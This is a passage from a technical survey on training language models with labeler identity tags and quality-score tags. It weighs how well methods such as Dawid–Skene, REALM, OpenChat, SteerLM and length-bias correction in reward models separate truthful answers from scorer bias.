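A developer without trusted answers can still estimate each labeler's reliability from the pattern of agreement among labelers. The standard method, from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene, estimates a table for each labeler of how often they give each label when a particular answer is true. Anna's table might show that she calls 30 percent of harmless comments toxic but rarely misses a toxic one.

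The method needs the true answers to fill in each labeler's table of error rates, and it needs those tables to estimate the true answers, so it alternates between the two. It can start from the majority vote and count how often each labeler disagrees with it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, uses the probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

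Here is one step for a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely at first. Anna is right 90 percent of the time, and Ben and Carla 60 percent. Anna says yes, and the other two say no:

- If the truth is yes, the chance of these three labels is 0.9 · 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.144.
- If the truth is no, it is 0.1 · 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.036.

The probability of yes is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80 percent, so Anna outweighs the majority.

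Multiplying the three chances is correct only if the labelers err independently, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, a mistake by Ben does not make the same mistake by Carla more likely. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption in their method, but shared bias violates it.

If the 100 questions in the example are all yes-or-no questions, the error rates that best fit the labels put each labeler's accuracy at about 89 percent instead of the actual 80, because the shared errors look like correct answers. The method still chooses the majority answer to every question and gets 90 percent right. But it assigns a probability of 99.8 percent to every answer that all three labelers gave, including the ten shared errors, although only 86 percent of those unanimous answers are right.

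#### Reliability inside the training loss

Dawid and Skene's method settles on one label per question before any language model trains. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead estimate reliability during training. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label = y | x, i) = βᵢ · P(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

K is the number of possible answers, P(y | x) is the language model's prediction, and βᵢ is labeler i's expertise, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

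The formula reduces the influence of unreliable labelers. Compared with ordinary training, each label keeps only this share of its pull on the model:

βᵢ · P(y | x) / (βᵢ · P(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ) / K)

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a labeler picks one that the model gives a 5 percent probability. The label keeps 64 percent of its usual influence if the labeler's β is 0.9, but 2 percent if β is 0.1.

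REALM uses the labeler's identity only in the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The labeler's name never appears in the text, and the developers discard the β values after training. The finished model has one set of answers and no identity tag, so users don't have to choose a tag, but they can't ask what Anna would say. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't yet work for free text.

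Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on four sets of real ratings with Flan-T5, a family of language models with up to 780 million parameters. These are the accuracies for the largest model:

| Dataset | One label per text: ordinary training | One label per text: REALM | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid and Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 85.7% | 89.2% | 85.2% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
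| Toxicity | 66.4% | 69.7% | 68.9% | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Film reviews | 85.7% | 89.6% | 88.3% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Emotions | 63.2% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 61.3% | 62.7% |

On the first three datasets, where the raters differed widely in quality, REALM was the best method in all 12 configurations, which covered two model sizes and both amounts of labels. It beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 points. REALM made almost no difference on the emotions dataset, where the raters were trained and about equally good.

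The gains might be smaller in an ordinary pool of raters, because the researchers kept only the raters who agreed most and least with the reference labels. They kept 150 from each end for the two Wikipedia datasets (personal attacks and toxicity) and 20 from each end for the film reviews. The results also can't show any bias that the raters share with the reference labels.

#### When each labeler errs in a fixed way

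Ghiasvand and colleagues also ran simulations on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with three invented labelers each time. In the hardest pool, one labeler was right 90 percent of the time and the other two only 10 percent. REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of the 162 simulated configurations, by 5.0 points on average.

Some of the simulated labelers made random errors. Others made systematic errors: whenever they erred, they chose the answer a fixed number of places after the correct one. That number was different for each labeler, so the errors were individual quirks rather than a shared bias.

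In the hardest pool, the largest model's average gain was 17.3 points with random errors but only 4.8 with systematic ones, which the paper describes as the hardest case. The smaller gain seems to come from a flaw in the simulation. When there are only two possible answers, a labeler whose errors move the answer two places along returns to the correct one, so that labeler was always right, whatever accuracy the researchers had assigned. This would explain why ordinary training gave identical results for all three pools of labelers when there were two possible answers. With three possible answers, the same thing happens to a different labeler.

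The three benchmarks with four or five possible answers don't seem to have this problem. In their hardest pool, the average gain across model sizes was 6.9 points with random errors and 7.3 with systematic ones. REALM therefore seems to handle systematic errors about as well as random ones, even though its formula assumes random guessing. The reliable labeler's answers probably fit best with what the model had already learned in pretraining, which would let training raise that labeler's β.

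Dawid and Skene's method did badly when two poor labelers outnumbered a good one, because the poor labelers pulled its estimates toward a false consensus. On one set of four-option science questions, it led to an accuracy of 19 percent, compared with 45 percent for ordinary training and 57 percent for REALM.

A third kind of simulated error comes closer to a shared bias. When the labelers erred, they all leaned toward the same wrong option, and REALM still gained 6.4 points on the same three benchmarks. But the good labeler was wrong only 10 percent of the time, so the data still contained correct answers tied to one labeler. Nobody tested the harder case in which every labeler usually makes the same mistake. REALM would then have no reliable labeler to learn from, and only the model's earlier knowledge could help.

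### Do models learn from identity tags?

The argument so far assumes that a model can learn what each tag stands for. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this with BERT, an early language model, in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* They used three datasets in which crowdworkers had written the questions or sentences, and put the worker's identifier in front of each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On CommonsenseQA it rose from 53.6 to 55.3 percent, which could be due to chance.

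The answer counted as correct for a crowdworker's question is the one the worker had in mind. Identifying the worker may therefore have raised accuracy here only by making that answer easier to guess, without making the answers more truthful.

BERT could also identify many of the workers without a tag. On CommonsenseQA, it recognised the five most productive workers with scores between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1, though it did much worse on MNLI. A model can therefore learn a person's habits from their style even if the developer removes every name. Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by 12 to 23 points when the questions came from workers who weren't in the training data.

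Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found a similar pattern with a newer model, Llama 3 8B. Their data had about 148,000 ratings by 2,614 people, who judged how polite, offensive, intimate, safe or positive a text was. The researchers put an identifier for the rater, such as "unique identifier 42", before each text and trained the model to predict that person's rating. The model predicted ratings much better with the identifier than with the text alone, and also better than when it was given the person's age, gender, race and education.

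Neither the identifier nor the demographic details improved predictions for people the model hadn't seen in training. The details mainly helped with people who had a unique combination of them, so they worked like an identifier. A new labeler's tag is therefore useless until the model has trained on some of that person's ratings. These models predicted ratings instead of writing answers, but they show that a model can learn to associate an arbitrary tag with a person's judgments.

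#### Which sources a model comes to trust

Developers could instead state each source's reliability in words, but models respond to such statements unevenly. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong suggestion and varied the stated reliability of its source. As the stated reliability rose from 20 to 90 percent, a Gemma model went from following the suggestion 1 percent of the time to 59 percent, while a Claude model went only from 3 to 20 percent. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models moved toward a suggested answer even when the prompt said its source was right 0 percent of the time. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) reports that fact-checking models base their verdicts on reliability labels, and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. All three studies put the label in the prompt,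 so they don't show what a model would learn from tags in its training data.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested tags in training. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them. The data also contained definitions of the aliases, such as one stating that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the questions and answers, and definitions with the second never did.

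The researchers then trained the model further on definitions of new aliases, with no questions about them. All the new definitions were true, and only the tag differed. The model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. In smaller models, it became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

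This suggests that a model can learn which labelers are reliable without being told. It can also rely too heavily on a labeler's name. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time in the first stage, the model learned false definitions with that tag more readily than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though its training data included answers that showed which definitions were true.

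In this experiment, "reliable" means consistent with the rest of the training data, whether or not it is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could therefore treat common misunderstandings as reliable. On the ten questions that Anna, Ben and Carla all get wrong, a fourth labeler who answered correctly would look unreliable.

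## When each kind of tag leaves truth and bias mixed

One test shows whether a tag, of either kind, separates truth from bias. Take two tag values, c₁ and c₂, that both occur often enough in the training data for the model to learn them, and give the model the same questions under each. Write E[T | c] for the average accuracy of its answers under tag c, and E[B | c] for the average amount of a biasing feature, such as length. The tag separates truth from bias if some pair of values gives

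E[T | c₁] ≠ E[T | c₂] while E[B | c₁] = E[B | c₂]

Truth and bias are mixed if no two tags differ in average accuracy while matching in average length. This can happen because every change of tag affects both, or because no change of tag affects accuracy. Measured averages are almost never exactly equal, so researchers have to decide how small a difference in length to treat as zero.

Some biases are errors, such as when Anna, Ben and Carla all include the antenna in the tower's height. An answer that repeats such an error is wrong, so the test for these biases is whether any available tag produces the right answer.

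| Tag | Situation | What changing the tag does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | The scorer nearly observes the truth | Changes accuracy | Separated, except for errors the scorer misses |
| Score | The bias doesn't vary in the data | Changes accuracy but not the biasing feature | Separated |
| Score | The bias varies and the score is the only tag | Usually changes both | Usually mixed |
| Score | Developers average several scorers with a shared bias | Changes both, with less noise | Usually mixed |
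| Identity | Labelers make different errors on the same topics | Replaces one labeler's errors with another's | Separated |
| Identity | There is only one labeler | Nothing useful | Mixed |
| Identity | All labelers share an error | Leaves the error in place | Mixed |
| Identity | Each labeler handled different topics | Changes labeler and topic together | Mixed |
| Identity | The source name works as a grade | Changes accuracy and style together | Usually mixed |
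| Identity | The model ignores the tag | Nothing | Mixed |

### Scorers that nearly observe the truth

Program tests check only the output, so comments, variable names and a confident tone can't affect the result. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system trained on correct and incorrect solutions that people submitted to programming contests. Before each problem description, the developers added a few lines about the solution, including its programming language and whether it was correct. They always asked the finished model for a correct solution.

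AlphaCode writes many candidate programs, discards those that fail the examples in the problem description, and submits up to ten of the rest. With 1,000 candidates per problem, adding the correctness tag raised the share of problems solved from 6.8 to 10.6 percent. With a million candidates, the share rose only from 22.4 to 23.2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Discarding failed candidates probably provides some of the same benefit as the tag. The developers added the tag together with a second training task, predicting whether a solution was correct, so the tag may not account for the whole gain.

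A tag like this is only as accurate as the tests behind it. The developers examined one accepted program by hand for each of 50 problems. With about 12 tests per problem, 62 percent of the accepted programs were wrong. They then generated more tests and dropped poorly tested problems, which left about 200 tests per problem and cut the share of wrong programs to 4 percent. That is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could be from below 1 percent to about 14 percent. Another 42 percent gave the right output but were too slow for the contest rules.

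These rates probably overstate the errors in the tags. They come from programs that a model wrote in up to a million attempts per problem, which gives wrong programs many chances to pass. People wrote the tagged solutions, and the verdicts on them probably came from the contest sites, which have fuller tests.

The contest sites make mistakes too. *Codehacks* (2025) cites a study that ran extra tests on 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems in AlphaCode's dataset and found wrongly accepted solutions for 43.1 percent of the problems. But a problem counts toward that figure if even one of its accepted solutions is wrong, and the average problem had 577, so the share of wrong tags could be as low as 0.1 percent.

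Newer work confirms that the choice of tests matters. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the researchers used more tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that many tests in AlphaCode's dataset were incorrect, so they could also reject correct programs. *CodeHacker* (2026) adds that weak checkers (the programs that compare outputs) can cause false verdicts. Wrong programs that pass get the same "correct" tag as right ones, which hides their errors.

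Even when a test is perfect, a tag based on it can change more about a model's output than its correctness. In AlphaCode's training data, Python made up about 30 percent of all solutions but about 40 percent of the correct ones, because 47 percent of the Python solutions were correct, compared with 27 percent of the C++ solutions. With a correctness tag alone, asking for a correct solution would have made the model write Python more often, although the tests don't favor any language. AlphaCode avoided this because its prompts also stated the language.

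### Scorers with a bias

A biased scorer can still produce tags that separate truth from bias if the feature it favors never varies in the data. Suppose the earlier scorer, which likes a confident tone, rates 1,000 answers that all hedge, 600 of them correct. It gives a top score to 40 percent of the correct answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones, so 240 correct answers and 40 wrong ones receive that score. Asking for a top score then lowers the error rate from 40 to 14 percent without changing the tone, because every answer in the data hedges.

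If all the answers sounded confident, the top tag would lower the error rate only to 29 percent, because this scorer gives top scores to half of the wrong answers in that tone. The tag would still pass the test, because passing requires only that accuracy can change without the bias, even if the change is small. A constant tone in the tagged data is also not a complete safeguard, because the model learned other tones in pretraining and a request for a 10 might bring them back.

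When the biasing feature varies, a score tag usually doesn't let the user adjust truth and that feature separately. In the earlier linear example, requesting a higher score raises both expected truth and expected length.

Exceptions occur when the relation is less regular. Suppose short wrong answers tend to score 3, long correct answers 7, and short correct answers 9. Answers that score 3 and 9 then have about the same length but very different accuracy, so this pair of tag values passes the test. Developers can look for such pairs before training by comparing the average length and accuracy of the texts at each score, at least for questions with known answers.

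#### Averaging several scorers

Averaging scorers removes noise and can also cancel biases that point in opposite directions. Of the five reward models in the earlier maths experiment, only the oldest favoured padded solutions, so averaging their scores would partly cancel the effect of length. But all five penalised hedging, so a tag based on their average would still favour answers without hedges.

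Truth and bias also get mixed when agreement decides what counts as correct. When AlphaCode's developers generated new tests, they kept only those for which 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. A mistake shared by all 30 would have become part of the test. About a quarter of their validation problems seemed to have several right answers. For these, their judging program accepted only the output that most human solutions gave, so it could reject a correct program for giving an unusual answer.

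*X-Coder* (2026) measured how often such votes are wrong. The researchers had one model write eight solutions to each of 500 programming tasks and treated the most common output as correct. When checked against verified outputs, these labels had a false-positive rate of 5.27 percent. Using more solutions made the labels more accurate, so some of the errors were noise. The rest could be mistakes the model makes consistently.

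Adding attempts to a majority vote makes a consistent mistake more likely to win. Suppose a model gives the same wrong output in 70 percent of its attempts and the right one in 30 percent. The wrong output wins a vote of three attempts 78 percent of the time and a vote of 15 attempts 95 percent of the time.

### Too few labelers, or the same error

Changing an identity tag from Anna to Ben replaces her quirks with his. With only one labeler, there is no other tag to choose.

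This is common when an AI model supplies the labels. GPT-4 assigned all the scores in UltraFeedback, the dataset from the earlier experiments on requesting a 10, so a tag naming GPT-4 as the scorer would be the same on every text. Leaving the tag out wouldn't help much, because the model would either answer as it does with the tag or revert to its pretraining behavior, which differs from the labeler's in too many ways to isolate one bias.

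Several labelers who all make the same error are no better than one for separating that error from the truth. A set of tags can therefore separate some biases from the truth but not others. In the earlier example, the tags for Anna, Ben and Carla separate out the 30 errors that only one of them makes, but not the ten that all three share.

### Labelers who handled different topics

A developer might send medical questions to one person and geography questions to another. Each person's tag then also stands for a topic. Suppose Anna and Ben would have these accuracies if they both answered questions on both subjects:

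| | Medicine | Geography |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 65% | 95% |
| Ben | 60% | 90% |

Anna is 5 points better than Ben at both subjects, but geography is 30 points easier than medicine. If Anna answers only the medical questions and Ben only the geography questions, she scores 65 percent and he scores 90 percent. Ben then looks 25 points better, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Ben's tag is also unpredictable on medical questions, because the data contain no medical answers from him. The model might answer as Anna would, since all the medical answers in the data are hers. Or it might carry over something from Ben's geography answers, such as his tone, without reflecting what he knows or gets wrong about medicine.

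Some overlap between the labelers' topics fixes this. If each of them does 10 percent of their work in the other's subject, the model trains on all four combinations of labeler and subject, and a developer can compare the two labelers within each subject. The overall averages, 68 percent for Anna and 87 percent for Ben, would still be misleading.

Web addresses have the same problem when developers use them as identity tags. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues note that the domain usually reflects a page's format and quality, while the rest of the address usually reflects its topic. A model that writes more accurately under one address may have learned that the site's writers are careful, or only that the site covers easier subjects.

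### Source names that work as grades

Some developers choose an identity tag because they believe one source is better than the others. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online. About 6,000 were with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5. Every turn carried a marker for its source, and users of the finished model always set the GPT-4 marker.

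Wang and colleagues also gave each source a reward, with a higher one for GPT-4. With c for the source and r for its reward, the best possible model has the same form as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, except that the conversations from source c take the place of the original model:

π*(y | x, c) = π(y | x, c) · exp(r / β) / Z

Here π(y | x, c) is how often source c gives response y to prompt x. Because r is the same for every response from a source, so is the factor exp(r / β), and dividing by Z cancels it. Under the GPT-4 tag, the best possible model reproduces the GPT-4 conversations, good and bad, because GPT-4's correct and wrong answers get the same reward.

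In practice, the reward only sets how much each conversation counts in training, with a weight of 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. The 64,000 or so GPT-3.5 conversations count as much as 6,400 GPT-4 conversations, so the two sources have roughly equal influence.

The tag mattered much more than the weights. The table gives the average win rate on three benchmarks where an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

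| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Source tags and weights | 77.3% |
| Source tags only | 74.0% |
| Weights only | 60.5% |
| Neither | 52.7% |

The win rate also dropped substantially when the researchers gave the finished model the GPT-3.5 tag. The model had clearly learned a difference between the two sources, but these results don't show how much of that difference is accuracy. GPT-4's answers may also have differed from GPT-3.5's in length, layout and tone, and people may have asked it different questions. With only two tag values, a user who picks one gets all of these differences together.

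The choice of judge makes this harder to sort out because the main judges were GPT-4 models, which may give higher scores to answers that resemble GPT-4's. When the researchers used GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as judges on one benchmark, their model still beat the other open models of its size. That makes a preference for GPT-4's style a less likely explanation, but all the judges could be biased toward long or confident answers. On a set of exam questions with known answers, the model scored 36.4 percent, compared with 35.0 percent before fine-tuning, but the researchers didn't report a score for a version without tags.

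They concede that judging quality by source may be "overly simplistic". A GPT-4 conversation with a serious error gets a better tag than an excellent GPT-3.5 conversation.

Models can also pick up a source's reputation without any assigned reward. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, pretrained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with the web domain in front of each page. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model got 60.9 percent right when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 percent with no address, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. Addresses the researchers invented to suit each benchmark also helped, but only by half a point on average over ten benchmarks. A multiple-choice test can't show whether the trivia site's address would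 also make the model write like a trivia site.

A source name could work as a grade and still pass the test if the sources differed only in accuracy. For example, a developer could have an expert correct the factual errors in a set of articles without changing the style, then tag the original and corrected versions as two sources. Prompting a model with the corrected version's tag would then be a request for fewer errors in the same style.

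### Tags that the model ignores

A model may not learn to use an identity tag, because it can often identify the labeler from the text, as it could for some crowdworkers in the experiments with BERT.

Averaged over many answers, a tag that identifies the labeler can't lower the model's total prediction penalty for an answer by more than the uncertainty about who wrote it. With two equally common labelers, that limit is log 2, or about 0.69, however long the answer is. This equals the penalty for a single token with a probability of 0.5. If an answer has 500 tokens with an average penalty of 1 each, the tag can reduce the total by at most 0.14 percent.

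The limit is even lower if the prompt reveals who the labeler is. If Anna answered all the medical questions and Ben all the geography questions, the tag adds no information, so training does not push the model to use it.

A small gain in prediction can still be enough. OpenChat had only two source tags, and they made a large difference to its answers. But the model did much worse when Wang and colleagues put the tag only at the beginning of each conversation instead of in every turn. They suggest that models tend to lose track of the start of a long conversation. Another possible reason is that the earlier replies already show which source they came from, so the model gains little from attending to the tag. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

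To check whether a model ignores its tags, a developer can give it the same prompts under different tags. If the answers vary no more across tags than they do when repeated under one tag, the tag has no effect. The check should include conversations that begin with one labeler's replies and continue under another's tag, because the text and the tag conflict there.

### Web addresses and quality scores in pretraining

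Fan and colleagues compared the two kinds of tag directly in two studies from 2025. Both used models with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, with either the page's full web address or its educational-value score as the tag. They tested the models on nine benchmarks, with five solved examples in each prompt. The table gives the average scores:

| Tag in training | *URLs Help, Topics Guide* | *Beyond URLs* |
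|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| Fine-grained quality score | – | 47.3 |
| Web address and coarse quality score | 46.1 | – |

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan and colleagues) reports that web addresses raised the average by 1.1 points, while coarse quality scores made no real difference. Addresses no longer helped when the model also got the coarse score. With no solved examples in the prompt, the gain from addresses was only 0.2 points.

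The coarse score had three values, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that round to 3, 4 or 5. *Beyond URLs* also tested the unrounded rating, which gave two-digit scores from about 25 to 50. Using these finer scores raised the average result to 47.3, close to the result for addresses. Combining the finer score with the address sped up learning at first, but the final result was about the same as with no tag.

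The second study doesn't independently confirm the first. The two papers report identical results on every benchmark for the untagged model and the one with coarse scores, so the second probably reused the first paper's runs.

These results don't show whether identity tags separate truth from bias better than score tags. The tag slot was empty during testing, so the averages in the table show how tags in training affected what the models learned, not what a user gets by choosing one tag value over another. Testing whether a tag leaves truth and bias mixed requires results under at least two of its values.

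The benchmarks wouldn't reveal an inherited bias. For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to a fixed set of answers or continuations. The model didn't write any text, so there was no length or tone to measure.

A tag doesn't need a meaning to speed up learning. When Gao and colleagues replaced each web domain with a random string, their model did as well as with the real domains. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked about as well. The researchers conclude that tags help mainly by grouping related documents. A tag can group related documents whether or not the groups differ in accuracy.

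For one comparison in the first study, Fan and colleagues did put "Quality Score: 5" before each question, which raised the average of the model with coarse scores from 46.6 to 47.0. Nearly all of that gain came from CommonsenseQA, which rose from 41.0 to 44.3. The untagged model had scored 45.1 on the same questions, so requesting the top score only recovered most of what the model with coarse scores had lost there.

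## Separating the bias with further tags or corrected scores

When a score rewards both accuracy and length, a model can't tell from the score alone which of the two got an answer a 9. Developers can supply that information in a second tag, or remove the effect of length from the score before turning it into a tag. Both remedies require them to know about the bias. They can also name the scorer next to the score, or describe the scorer's standard in words. These options require less knowledge of the bias but rely more on what the model can infer.

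### A separate tag for the known bias

In the earlier linear example, where S = T + 0.5 · B + N, a request for a score of 3 gave an expected truth of 2 and an expected length of 1. Suppose each training text also carries a tag for its length. A user can then request a score of 3 and a length of b, and the expected truth is

E[T | S = 3, B = b] = (3 − 0.5 · b) · Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(N))

For answers of average length, b is 0 and the expected truth is 3 · 1 / 1.25, or 2.4. Length no longer accounts for any of the high score, so truth accounts for more of it. In the data where truth varied little, the length tag raises the expected truth from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the expected length from 2 to 0.

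About half of the length tag's gain in expected truth, from 2 to 2.4, comes from requesting rarer answers. Among answers of average length, about 1 in 270 scores 3 or more, compared with 1 in 140 of all answers. If the two requests were equally rare, the tag would raise the expected truth only to about 2.2.

The formula also favours asking for short answers. The expected truth is 3.2 with b = −2, compared with only 1.6 with b = 2, because an answer that scored 3 despite being very short must have been very good. But the model has few examples to learn from when the request is for an unusual combination of score and length. Even at average length, only about one in ten of the answers that score 3 or more is within a quarter of a standard deviation of the requested length.

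#### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained language models with several tags at once. Their method has four steps:

1. People rate responses on several attributes, and an attribute model learns to predict the ratings.
2. The attribute model labels a larger collection of responses.
3. A language model trains on each response with its labels in front, in the form "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
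4. The language model writes new responses with quality set to 9, the attribute model rates them, and the language model trains again on these responses and their new ratings.

The tags give separate control over some attributes. When the researchers raised the toxicity tag from 0 to 9, an outside classifier's average toxicity rating rose from 0.063 to 0.104.

This first version had no tag for length or correctness. Its largest model wrote the longest answers of the eight models compared, averaging 1,906 characters against 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. Dong and colleagues say this may have raised its ratings from GPT-4, which tends to prefer long answers. On a chess-style rating scale, it led the best model trained with another method by 74 points with GPT-4 as the judge and by 59 points with human judges. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4's bias was slight. The evidence is weak,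 because each rating had a margin of error of about 90 points and people may like long answers too.

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues added five tags, each on a scale from 0 to 4, including one for correctness and one for verbosity. Raising the verbosity tag increased the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters, so users can control length directly. However, Wang and colleagues didn't report how accurate the answers were at each length, so it's unclear whether the tag separates length from correctness.

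For their main results, they set verbosity to 4 along with the other four tags. They also trained versions with one of the tags left out:

| Tags in training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | TruthfulQA (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.54 | 56.1 | 1,193 |
| All except helpfulness | 7.17 | 57.5 | 1,086 |
| All except correctness | 6.92 | 54.7 | 1,175 |
| All except verbosity | 7.07 | 52.2 | 1,022 |
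| None | 6.29 | 49.3 | 604 |

MT-Bench uses GPT-4 as the judge, so some of the gain in that column may come from length. TruthfulQA, as used here, measures the probability a model gives to true answers from a fixed list, so longer answers can't raise the result.

The model without a verbosity tag still wrote answers 69 percent longer than the untagged model's. Nobody had asked it for long answers, so the extra length must have come with the high values of the other tags. The weak form of the thesis predicts this, although more helpful or more complex answers may also need more words.

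Leaving out the helpfulness tag slightly raised the TruthfulQA result. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can become more correct when it isn't also steered toward helpfulness, which fits the idea that helpfulness ratings reflect something besides truth. But the difference is only 1.4 points, based on one training run with the tag and one without.

In the linear example, asking for very long answers should lower accuracy, but the TruthfulQA result was about 4 points higher with the verbosity tag at its maximum than without the tag. Verbosity may not be a pure bias in these data, or the difference may be partly due to chance. A clearer test would keep the other tags at 4, vary only verbosity, and check the answers against a key.

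A separate tag is also useful only if the model follows it, which is why Wang and colleagues added the extra training in SteerLM 2.0. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a re-implementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and reached a very large perplexity. That version used a different training procedure, so the original may not have the same problem.

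#### Unknown and badly measured biases

A tag for one bias can strengthen another. Suppose the scorer also likes a confident tone, C, as much as it likes length:

S = T + 0.5 · B + 0.5 · C + N

If C also has a variance of 1 and is independent of the rest, requesting a 3 without further tags gives an expected truth of 1.71 and an expected confidence of 0.86. Adding a length tag set to 0 raises expected truth to 2 and expected confidence to 1, because truth and tone must account for more of the high score when length is fixed. A developer who checks only length and accuracy would see an improvement and miss the change in tone.

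Poor measurement also weakens the remedy. If half of the variation in the length tag is random error, a request for a score of 3 at average length gives an expected truth of 2.18 instead of 2.4, and the expected length is still 0.55. Developers can easily count length instead of relying on a rater's impression of verbosity, but to tag a confident tone or flattery, someone has to build a classifier, which may have biases of its own.

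With SteerLM, the scorer also rates the attributes. The correctness tag is a score tag too, so an invented reference that fools the raters gets a 4 for correctness. Adding a verbosity tag doesn't change that. The fourth step can reinforce the mistake, because the attribute model may give a 9 for quality to a new response with the same kind of hidden error, and the language model then trains on it. This step added little in the original experiments, and HelpSteer dropped it.

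Developers also have to choose their tags before training. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable by Design* that anyone who picks a few tags by hand and later needs another has to restart training. They instead built tags from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic or style. They combined 7,208 such features into 844 tags and marked each stretch of pretraining text with some tags that applied to it and some that didn't.

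If a developer found a bias after training, they could describe it in a sentence and let a program choose the matching tags. The match is rough, since tags chosen this way had a similarity of 0.41 (where 1 is perfect) to tags fitted from labelled examples. Castillo and colleagues report strong steering that also resists adversarial prompts, but their tags describe content and contain no quality score. Testing whether tags can separate a scorer's bias from truth would take a further experiment.

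### Correcting the score before tagging

Instead of adding a tag, a developer can subtract the effect of length from the score. The simplest way is regression, which fits a straight line to the scores and lengths in the data. In the linear example, the line rises by 0.5 points per unit of length, so the corrected score is

S′ = S − 0.5 · B = T + N

Requesting a corrected score of 3 gives an expected truth of 2.4 and an expected length of 0, the same as with a length tag set to 0. The correction makes better use of the data, because both long and short answers can have a corrected score of 3, whereas only answers near the requested length match the length tag. However, the correction doesn't let the user choose the length.

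#### When longer answers really are better

The regression removes everything in the score that varies with length, whether or not it is bias. Suppose longer answers are more accurate on average because they contain more of the relevant facts:

T = 0.5 · B + U

U is the part of true quality, T, that is unrelated to length. Its variance is 0.75, which keeps the variance of T at 1. The scorer is the same as before. Scores now rise by one point per unit of length, half from the scorer's bias and half from real quality, and the regression subtracts both halves.

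The table shows the expected truth when a user requests a score two standard deviations above average, which is equally rare in every case:

| | No correction | Regression on length | Subtracting only the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length is unrelated to truth | 1.63 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Longer answers are more accurate | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.79 |

When longer answers are more accurate, the regression does more harm than leaving the bias in. Subtracting only the bias works whether or not longer answers are more accurate, but a developer can't tell from the scores and lengths alone how much of the slope is bias. To find out, the developer needs some answers whose accuracy is known independently, or an experiment that makes answers longer without adding content, such as padding correct maths solutions.

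Corrections can also overshoot, as probably happened with the four newer reward models in that experiment, which penalised padding.

#### Fitting the shape of the bias

Length bias may not be linear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained an ordinary reward model on human preferences, then trained a small network to predict its rewards from length alone. Reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly.

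A fixed penalty per token would lower the scores of long answers too much if the effect of length levels off. For example, if length adds 1 point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of 0.5 points per 100 tokens removes 2.5 points from a 500-token answer, which gained only 1 point from its length.

In the last stage, the reward model trains to predict human preferences while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The two models take turns to train, so that the small network can pick up any length bias that remains. The table shows how often the reward model based on Gemma2-9B agreed with people about which of two responses was better:

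| Method | People preferred the longer response | People preferred the shorter response | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% |
| ODIN (separate outputs for length and quality) | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| Bias fitting | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The ordinary reward model did slightly worse than chance on pairs where people preferred the shorter response. Bias fitting made it about equally good at those pairs and at pairs where people preferred the longer response. A second reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, changed in the same way but by less, and its overall agreement fell from 70.1 to 69.8 percent.

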